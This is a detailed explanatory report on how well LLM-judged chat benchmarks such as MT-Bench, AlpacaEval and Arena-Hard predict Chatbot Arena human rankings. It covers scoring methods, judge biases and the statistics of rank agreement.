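# How well automatic chat benchmarks predict Chatbot Arena human rankings

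## What are Chatbot Arena and the chat benchmarks judged by language models?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The votes feed a leaderboard that companies and researchers widely cite as a measure of how good a chat model is. Several automatic benchmarks, chiefly MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, imitate the Arena by having a language model grade or compare the answers instead of a human. This costs between 10 and 25 dollars per tested model. Their developers defend these benchmarks mainly by showing that their rankings are similar to the Arena's. If they are right, a company can cheaply predict how human voters would rank a new model.

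Chatbot Arena, or the Arena for short, began in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. It later moved to its own website and was renamed LMArena, then Arena. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million by April 2025. People from LMSYS also built MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two of the three benchmarks this report compares with the Arena. The third, AlpacaEval, comes from Stanford.

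### From one vote to a leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts. The platform sends each prompt to two models and shows the answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can vote immediately or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. There are four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes this procedure. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the same steps in *Chatbot Arena* and add that a keyword filter removes conversations that mention a company or model name, because a voter who knows which model is which is no longer voting blind.

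In the data up to January 2024 (about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users), these conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% were in English.

A vote records which of two answers one person liked. To turn many votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a single number, its Bradley-Terry score, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of winning. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

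P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A's probability of winning is 50% when the scores are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. The researchers fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. This means minimising the sum of −[h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)] over all votes, where h is 1 if A won the vote and 0 if B won, and p is the probability from the formula. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the researchers fix one model's score at zero. They also give each vote less weight the more often the platform draws that pair, so that common pairings don't count for more than rare ones.

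The leaderboard converts these raw scores to the scale of the Elo system, which is familiar from chess and which the Arena itself used before it switched to Bradley-Terry. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) describes the conversion, which multiplies each score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, with one model fixed at a round number such as 1000. For a gap of 100 points, dividing by 174 gives 0.576, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.576)) is 0.64, so the higher model should win 64% of the votes between the two. A gap of 20 points gives 53%, and a gap of 400 points gives 91%.

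The fit also estimates win rates for pairs of models that rarely meet. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. But because each model gets only one score, the fit can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The scores are estimates, so each has a confidence interval. A model's rank on the leaderboard is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

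The score is an average over whatever visitors ask, so it depends on the mix of topics. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations, so the two models would look nearly equal if visitors asked only about films.

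### Why developers want a substitute

Collecting votes takes time. In early 2024 the Arena averaged about 8,000 votes per model and received 1,000 to 2,000 a day across the whole site. A new model that appeared in one battle in five would have needed roughly three to six weeks to reach that average. Traffic has grown since, but a team training a model may want to compare many versions of it and can hardly submit each one to a public vote.

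The platform favours pairs of models whose results would most reduce uncertainty. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this only slightly reduced the number of votes needed for a given precision in the scores, from 17,200 to 16,400.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the Arena can't be used for model development because of the cost of running so many live human evaluations. They still call it a "silver standard" that automatic benchmarks should try to approximate, describing it as the largest public collection of human judgements, though one with its own biases.

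### A language model as judge

Ordinary benchmarks avoid human graders by asking questions whose answers can be checked, such as multiple-choice questions. That doesn't work for a request to write a travel article. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text. These don't work either, because good articles about the same trip may have few phrases in common.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using a strong language model to judge answers. The researchers reasoned that developers often train such models on human preference ratings, so the models should have learned much of what people like. In one of their two basic set-ups, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In the other, it grades a single answer. In either set-up,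 the researchers can add a correct solution to the judge's instructions.

Comparison picks up smaller differences than grading does, but the number of pairs grows fast (20 models make 190 pairs). Grading needs only one pass per model, but grades can drift when the judge is replaced, probably more than comparisons would. As a compromise, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with a single shared opponent, the anchor.

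Zheng and colleagues also found faults in language-model judges that influenced later benchmarks. To test whether the order of the answers affects the verdict, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent for only 23.8% and mostly chose whichever answer came first. The test is hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart, but the results explain why careful benchmarks now show the judge each pair in both orders.

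GPT-4 also had trouble grading mathematics. In 20 trials, covering ten questions with the answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, sometimes on problems it solved when asked separately. Seeing the wrong answer seems to have misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Language model judges also tend to favour long answers, and perhaps their own. Even so, GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded, and the benchmarks went ahead on that basis.

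### One prompt through each benchmark

MT-Bench, from 2023, consists of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, the sciences and the humanities. Every question has two turns. One asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and the follow-up tells the model to rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. In another the model must compute f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and then find an x for which f(x) = 0. (f(2) is 0, so a model that gets the first turn right has the second handed to it, if it notices.)

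The judge, GPT-4, grades each turn from 1 to 10. For the second turn it is given the whole conversation, because it had trouble finding the model's previous reply in an earlier design with separate instructions for each turn. The final score is the mean of the 160 grades. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, and LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, 2.61. The strongest model of 2023 was about one point below the maximum, so later models had little room to score higher.

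AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions, which its developers picked to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chat model. The tested model and the anchor, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and replies with a single token, a small unit of text, that names the better one. The tested model's score on each instruction is the probability that the judge gave to the token naming its answer, so a narrow preference for that answer might count as 0.55 and a clear one as 0.98. The win rate is the average score over all 805 instructions, times 100.

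The anchor's win rate against itself is exactly 50, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30 into 70. In the results Dubois and colleagues published, Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 29.0, meaning that on average the judge gave its answer a 29% chance of being the better one. Since 2024, AlpacaEval's headline figure has been a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

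Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. LMSYS released version 0.1, with 500 prompts, in April 2024, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each tested model's answers with those of an anchor, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It is instructed to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the other two, to consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise, and then to choose one of five verdicts: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, which gives 1,000 verdicts per tested model.

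Li and colleagues print an example in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each wrote a folk melody in ABC notation, which represents tunes with letters and numbers. The judge composed its own melody in D major, then rated GPT-4's tune "slightly better" for its more traditional two-part form. It also wrote that neither answer had significant mistakes. But both tunes are marked as 4/4, and GPT-4's bars are half as long as they should be, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's are a beat short. The preference may well be defensible, but the example suggests that the judge's verdicts are plausible criticism that nobody has checked.

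The benchmark uses the verdicts to compute each model's win rate against the anchor, and it counts a decisive loss more heavily than a narrow one. It does this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, as the Arena does, but each model is compared only with the anchor, so ranking by score should give the same order as ranking by win rate. It estimates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the verdicts. On the paper's leaderboard, the anchor scores 50.0 by construction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 79.3 and Llama-2-7B scores 4.6.

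Version 2.0, from 2025, has 750 prompts and uses two anchors instead of one. It compares the tested model with OpenAI's o3-mini on hard prompts and with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing prompts. The judge still chooses among five verdicts, and the score includes style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The details below follow the appendix of Lushtaku and colleagues, with additions from the original papers.

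| Benchmark | Prompts | Anchor | Default judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80, two turns each | None for the standard score; GPT-3.5 Turbo in an optional comparison mode | GPT-4 | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval (2023; length-controlled since 2024) | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | The same model | Length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (April 2024) | 500 | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | Win rate from five-level verdicts, both answer orders |
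| Arena-Hard v2.0 (2025) | 750 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 in the software, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | As v0.1, with style control |

### How BenchBuilder selects Arena-Hard's prompts

Many of the prompts that Arena visitors type are useless for a benchmark, such as "Yo, what up my brother". Li and colleagues built a pipeline, BenchBuilder, that finds the useful prompts without human help. They created Arena-Hard v0.1 by running it on 200,000 prompts from the Arena.

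The pipeline first removes duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and everything not in English. It then converts each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar numbers into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scores every prompt from zero to seven, with one point each for specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The greeting above gets zero, "Who was the president of the US in 1975" gets four, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video gets seven.

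The pipeline drops prompts with fewer than six points and topics whose average is below five, though the announcement on Arena's own site gives the topic threshold as six. It then draws 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and takes two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts. The whole selection cost about 500 dollars.

To check GPT-4 Turbo's points, Li and colleagues compared them with the majority opinion of three other language models on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement. That comparison included no human check. They also repeated the selection with Llama-3-70B in place of GPT-4 Turbo and got a benchmark of similar quality, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model's judgment of what makes a good question.

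The researchers filtered the prompts because harder prompts show the differences between models more clearly. When they sampled 50 prompts at each number of points, the stronger model's win rate rose with the points for three pairs of models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. Two sets of 500 random Arena prompts reproduced the Arena's ranking clearly less well than the 500 filtered prompts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave six or more points to only 17.9% of a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts. Arena-Hard therefore uses a kind of prompt that makes up less than a fifth of the total, yet it predicts the votes of all visitors better than a representative sample of the same size. The easy prompts probably add mostly noise, since two competent models answer a greeting about equally well. But the filter also tilts the benchmark towards technical work, as Li and colleagues concede, so a model that is strongest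 in casual conversation has little chance to show it.

### Which benchmarks still run as designed

All three benchmarks depend on commercial models that their owners eventually withdraw. The most important is gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 Turbo version that judges both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a help page from the automation software company Make, lists it among the models that OpenAI retired on that date, along with gpt-4-0314, the anchor of Arena-Hard v0.1. The unofficial calendar *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives 23 October 2026 instead. The March date is more likely right, since a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* also gives it, disputes the October date, and adds that the model no longer works.

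The same calendar lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, MT-Bench's judge, and for o3-mini, one of the two anchors of Arena-Hard v2.0. GPT-4.1, the default judge in the v2.0 software, seems to be next. The title of a 30 October 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives its shutdown date as 14 January 2027. The official v2.0 leaderboard uses Google's Gemini 2.5 as judge, so GPT-4.1's shutdown wouldn't affect it directly.

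Losing an anchor does little harm, because its answers to a fixed list of prompts can be stored. Losing the judge is worse because, although the old scores stay on the leaderboard, nobody can add a new model on the same terms. People also might not notice that the judge has changed. Make tells customers on its page that requests to the retired models will go to GPT-4.1 automatically while the old name may remain on display, so an evaluation running through such a service would continue with a different judge.

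The benchmarks have stayed in use longer than their original judges. The official description of Arena-Hard v0.1, Hugging Face's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, recommends it to anyone who wants to know how a model might do on the Arena. Of the three benchmarks, only Arena-Hard has a second set of prompts from its developers. JudgeArena, software that Lushtaku and colleagues released in 2026, keeps the prompts of all three and lets the user choose the judge. They used it to score eight open-weight models, with Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B as the judge. The judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10 on every benchmark, whatever the original procedure was. They warn that the results aren't comparable with the published leaderboards. An AlpacaEval score from 2026 and one from 2024 may have little in common beyond the prompts and the anchor's answers.

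Their results also show how far the old anchors have fallen behind newer models. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model by the standards of 2026, won 78% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval and 81% with GPT-4's on Arena-Hard v0.1. On v2.0, which has harder prompts and newer anchors, it won 50%. A much stronger model could therefore score at most 19 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B on v0.1, but up to 50 points higher on v2.0.

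## How is agreement between two model rankings measured?

A language-model judge can agree with humans in two ways. It can pick the same answer as a person when both see the same pair, or a benchmark built on it can rank models in the same order as the Arena's voters do. Lushtaku and colleagues call measures of the first kind of agreement "local" and measures of the second "global". A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human votes more than 80% of the time, but this is a local result and doesn't by itself show that MT-Bench ranks models correctly.

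### How wrong verdicts can produce a right ranking

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 prompts, and people prefer A's answer on 600 of them and B's on 400. A noisy judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, at random. It wrongly gives B 180 of A's 600 wins and gives A 120 of B's 400, so the score becomes 540 to 460. The 300 mistakes cut A's lead from 200 prompts to 80, but A still ranks first.

A biased judge might get only 150 verdicts wrong, but all in B's favour, perhaps because B writes longer answers. A would then win 450 prompts and B would win 550. This judge agrees with people on 85% of the prompts, compared with 70% for the noisy judge, but ranks the two models in the wrong order.

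If w is the human win rate and e the share of random errors, the win rate to expect from the noisy judge is

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5)

As long as e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so random errors shrink a lead but don't reverse it on average. More prompts make the lead easier to detect. With 100 prompts, the noisy judge would put B level or ahead about one time in five, and with 1,000 prompts only about three times in a thousand. More prompts don't correct the biased judge's error. With 10,000 prompts, it would favour B by about 5,500 to 4,500.

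A consistent bias doesn't change a ranking if it affects all models equally. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a comparison of judge models on answers from nine other models, compares such a judge to a strict teacher whose marks are all too low but may still put the students in the right order. A preference for whichever answer comes first also has little effect on a ranking if the judge sees every pair in both orders. A preference for long answers is more likely to distort it because some models write longer answers to nearly every prompt.

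Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that tests of judges on single answers measure how many errors a judge makes, but not how those errors are spread across models. They tested 48 judges, made up of ten language models with four kinds of instructions each and eight reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. They had each judge assess Arena-Hard answers from 63 models, then compared its ranking of the models with the Arena's. The judges that did better on RewardBench, a test of single verdicts, weren't always better at ranking. The comparison with RewardBench is imperfect, because the instructions differed slightly from RewardBench's and some developers may have tuned their reward models to that test.

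### Cohen's kappa for single verdicts

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected if the judge and the person chose independently but kept their own overall rates of picking each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

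In the example above, people choose A 60% of the time and the noisy judge chooses it 54% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60 × 0.54 + 0.40 × 0.46 = 0.508, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.508) / 0.492 = 0.39. For the biased judge, chance agreement is 0.49 and kappa is 0.71, so kappa is also higher for the judge that gets the ranking wrong.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the two models closest to the human ratings matched them 79% of the time, but kappa between humans and models was 0.34 to 0.44. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) treats kappa values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, but notes that opinions vary.

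Agreement with Arena votes probably can't reach values that high. Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 conversations by hand and got a kappa of 0.2. They write that their automatic judges do better than this, but the highest value in their English results is 0.17. Each vote comes from one visitor, whose taste may be unusual, so a low kappa could mean a poor judge or just noisy votes.

### Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau for rankings

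For whole rankings, developers mostly report the Spearman correlation. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

When models tie, each is usually given the average of the ranks they would occupy. Spearman's correlation is then calculated as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, instead of with the shortcut formula. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks generated by language models, uses this method.

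Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.80 then means 90% of pairs are in the same order.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured kappa and tau on the same votes. They had five judges decide 4,000 Arena battles among nine models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 with the human votes, but its ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, with 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 21 of 36 pairs in the same order. The set-up lowers the kappas somewhat, because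 the researchers left out battles in which the human declared a tie but let the judges declare ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to name the voters' favourite reliably, using 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference. Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples, of up to 100 verdicts. It looks like the biased judge in the example, and it favoured Anthropic's models far more than the voters did. The taus alone couldn't have shown this bias, because nine models are too few to tell bias from noise. When Han and Kim simulated judges with purely random errors at the same rates, the range of simulated taus included the observed value for every judge.

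### A high correlation with the top five reversed

Suppose the Arena and a benchmark both rank 20 models, and the two rankings are identical except that the top five are reversed. The Arena's best model is fifth on the benchmark, its second is fourth, its third stays where it is, its fourth is second and its fifth is first. The differences in position are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and the sum of their squares is 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40. The other 15 models add nothing, so

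ρ = 1 − (6 × 40) / (20 × 399) = 1 − 240/7,980 = 0.97

Twenty models make 190 pairs. The ten pairs among the top five are in opposite orders and the other 180 agree, so

τ = (180 − 10) / 190 = 0.89

The benchmark puts every pair among the top five in the wrong order, so someone who used it to choose among the best models would pick the worst of the five. Most readers would still take either number as evidence of an excellent benchmark.

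The correlation is high because the two rankings agree on the order of 15 models. In the table, the top five are always reversed, and only the number of correctly ranked weaker models below them changes.

| Models in the ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

A developer could therefore raise the correlation from 0.76 to 0.97 by adding ten weak models, without changing anything about the benchmark.

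Neither measure depends on where in the ranking the errors are. Reversing the bottom five models would also give 0.97 and 0.89, though errors there matter to fewer people. Spearman penalizes large errors more heavily than tau does, because it squares the differences in position. If the benchmark instead swapped each model with its neighbour (first with second, third with fourth and so on), ten pairs would again be in the wrong order and tau would still be 0.89, but Spearman would rise to 0.98.

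### Why a wide spread of models raises the correlation

The number of models isn't the only thing that matters. Imagine that a benchmark estimates each model's Arena score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 40 points. If the standard deviation of the models' true scores is S, the expected correlation between estimates and true scores over many models is roughly

r = S / √(S² + 40²)

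For a mixed group of models with S = 150, this gives 0.97. For a group of similar models with S = 30, it gives 30/50 = 0.60. The benchmark is equally accurate in both cases, but in the mixed group the differences between models are large compared with the errors, so the errors rarely change the order.

A correlation depends on which models are compared, so it means little if the list of models isn't published. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which announced Arena-Hard, names the 20 models it used and describes them as the top 20 on the Arena in April 2024 that were also on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. These models differed widely in ability. Their Arena-Hard scores ranged from 8.6 for Vicuna-33B to 82.6 for the best model, a gap large enough to rank those two without a benchmark.

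### Benchmark agreement testing

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benchmark agreement testing, the practice of validating a new benchmark by its correlation with an established one. They collected results for over 200 models on more than 40 benchmarks, including the Arena, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and checked how much the outcome depends on choices that researchers often make arbitrarily.

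Agreement depended heavily on which models were compared. For each number of models, the researchers compared random selections with groups of neighbours in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. Agreement was lower among neighbours, and the difference grew as the groups became smaller. The researchers also measured how well AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks agreed with the Arena on the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models, and found that a benchmark could agree well over the longer list but poorly at the top. They write that the top three models are almost never the same across benchmarks.

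Small groups of models also gave unstable results, with the standard deviation of tau across random selections approaching 0.25. Tau between MT-Bench and the Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models chosen. The same benchmark could therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect, and a developer could try several lists of models and report only the best result.

Agreement also depends on which ranking is used as the reference. Over 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.82 with the Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure the quality of chat answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with no judge and no open-ended writing, had a tau of 0.76 with the Arena, not far below AlpacaEval's. Strong models tend to be strong at most things, so almost any reasonable test will agree with the Arena to some extent when the models differ widely.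 Perlitz and colleagues warn against concluding from high agreement that two benchmarks measure the same quality. A chat benchmark's correlation with the Arena should probably count as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds that of an exam like MMLU on the same models.

The third choice is which correlation measure to use. Some researchers use the Pearson correlation, which compares scores rather than ranks, and apply the same threshold for "high" agreement as they would to tau. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson values are consistently higher, by about 0.2. The line they fitted to their data gives a somewhat smaller difference, with a Pearson correlation of 0.64 at a tau of 0.5 and 0.90 at a tau of 0.8. A benchmark with a tau of 0.7 could therefore fail a threshold of 0.8 on tau but pass it on Pearson.

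They propose dropping fixed thresholds and comparing a benchmark's agreement with that of its peers. A benchmark passes if its agreement is no more than one standard deviation below the average of other benchmarks tested against the same reference. This takes account of the models used, but it is a lenient test, because if the peers' values follow a bell curve, about 84% of them pass even when agreement is poor overall. Fixed thresholds are still in use. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for assessing benchmarks, calls an average tau above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low.

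Perlitz and colleagues also recommend using at least ten models drawn at random from the whole range, reporting agreement separately for groups of different sizes, and replacing the single reference with an average of several benchmarks. Together, their recommendations on models, reference and measure cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Averaging the references makes sense for measuring general ability, but not for predicting Arena rankings, because the Arena is then the target even if it has faults.

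### How precise is a correlation from 20 models?

A correlation between two rankings of 20 models rests on 20 data points, even though each Arena score may come from thousands of votes and each benchmark score from hundreds of prompts. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.90 and n = 20, z is 1.47 and the 95% margin is 1.96/√17, or 0.48. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.96. For r = 0.95, the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.98, so the two overlap considerably. With 100 models, the interval around 0.90 would shrink to between 0.85 and 0.93.

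The formula slightly understates the uncertainty for rank correlations, and many researchers use the bootstrap instead. For a set of 20 models, they draw 20 at random, allowing repeats, recompute the correlation, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lushtaku and colleagues did this for the 20 models with the most battles in an Arena dataset, using 100 English prompts. The judge with the highest Spearman correlation, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 0.78, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.92. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.67, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.87. These results don't establish which of the two is the better judge for ranking models.

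The intervals for kappa in the same experiment were much narrower, for example 0.14 to 0.20, because the researchers resampled prompts rather than models. This precision makes kappa attractive for comparing judges, but kappa measures agreement on single verdicts, and leaderboard users care about the ranking.

Leaving out one model at a time is a weaker check than the bootstrap. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes in a company, reports a correlation of 0.92 between its ranking of 12 models and a ranking based on real changes. The correlation stayed at or above 0.90 whichever model was left out, but the lower end of its bootstrap interval was 0.50.

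Even the bootstrap treats the models as an independent random sample, which they aren't. Twelve of the 20 models on LMSYS's list came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, and several were successive versions of one another. If a judge gives one GPT-4 version high scores for its style, it probably gives the others high scores too. The interval therefore likely understates the true uncertainty.

### Measures that take account of uncertain scores

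Spearman and tau use only the order of the models, so a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of 30, even if the smaller lead would vanish in a second run. The Arena-Hard paper (Li et al.) therefore proposes three further measures, meant to be used together.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on the benchmark don't overlap. If 152 of 190 pairs have separate intervals, separability is 80%. This criterion is stricter than testing whether the difference between two scores is significant. Scores of 50 and 53, each with a margin of error of 2, have overlapping intervals, but if the errors are independent, the difference of 3 has a margin of about 2.8 and is statistically significant. Separability doesn't use human votes, so it measures how precise a benchmark is but not whether its ranking is right. For example, a program that ranked models by the length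 of their answers could separate most pairs and still be useless.

Confidence agreement also compares the benchmark with the Arena. A pair of models counts +1 if both rankings confidently separate the two models in the same order, −1 if both confidently separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking does not. The score is the average over all pairs. If both rankings confidently separate every pair, the score equals tau, so the example with the reversed top five would again give 0.89.

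LMSYS's announcement defines the average differently, over only the pairs that the Arena separates. If the Arena's intervals for the top five models all overlap, while both rankings separate the other 180 pairs, the paper's definition gives 180/190, or 95%. LMSYS's definition leaves out the ten reversed pairs and gives 100%. That is defensible, since the voters haven't established any order among those five, but a reader might wrongly conclude from the 100% that the benchmark can be trusted at the top. The published figures seem to follow LMSYS's definition. Li and colleagues report 90.9% for Arena-Hard, which is impossible under the paper's own definition because the Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs.

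Confidence agreement shows when a benchmark ranks models well but scores them imprecisely. In the same comparison, MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 with the Arena but a confidence agreement of about 27%.

The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecast. For each pair of models i and j, resampling the verdicts gives a probability p that i is worse than j. The outcome o is 1 if i really is below j on the Arena and 0 if it isn't. The score is the average over all N pairs:

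Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A benchmark that predicts the order of every pair correctly and with full confidence scores 0, and one that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. If two benchmarks rank a pair of models the same way, but one gives that order a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, they score 0.01 and 0.16 when the order is right. When it is wrong, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more cautious benchmark does better.

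To get p, Li and colleagues approximate each model's resampled scores with a bell curve. If two models score 50 and 53, with independent standard errors of 1, the probability that the higher-scoring model is better is 98%. The outcome o is always 0 or 1, even when the Arena results barely separate the two models, so a benchmark that reasonably gives such a pair 50% still receives a penalty of 0.25. Even a forecast based on human votes is imperfect. When LMSYS used a random sample of 20,000 votes among the 20 models to forecast the Arena's order, the Brier score was 0.08, where 0 is perfect.

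## How much agreement did the benchmarks' authors report?

The original validations of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard date from 2023 and 2024, when the strongest models were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3. The figures describe how the benchmarks did on the models of that time. Each benchmark's team also chose its own human votes, models and measure of agreement, so a higher number in this table doesn't necessarily mean a better benchmark.

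| Benchmark and year | Models | Judge | Human reference | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 2023 | 6 | GPT-4 | About 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 Arena votes | Over 80% agreement on single verdicts |
| AlpacaEval, 2023 | 9 | GPT-4 | Crowd workers | 69.2% agreement on single verdicts, Spearman 0.97 |
| AlpacaEval, 2023 | 22 | GPT-4 | Crowd workers, about 18,000 annotations | Pearson 0.94 |
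| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate, 2024 | 38 | GPT-4 Turbo | Arena | Spearman 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, April 2024 | 20 | GPT-4 Turbo | Arena, English votes | Confidence agreement 89.1%, Spearman 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, later paper | 20 | GPT-4 Turbo | Arena, hard English prompts, style control on both sides | Confidence agreement 98.6%, Spearman 0.986 |

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on two sets of human votes. Experts cast about 3,000 votes on answers to the MT-Bench questions, and visitors to the newly opened Arena cast another 3,000 on answers to their own prompts. GPT-4 picked the same answer as the human more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

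The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and counted a win only if it preferred the same answer both times. If its preference changed with the order, they recorded a tie. The figure of more than 80% excludes ties, so it leaves out these pairs, which were probably the hardest to judge. Chance agreement is about one half, so 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

The choice of models probably raised agreement too. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, and a person and an LLM judge will rarely disagree about which of those two wrote the better travel article.

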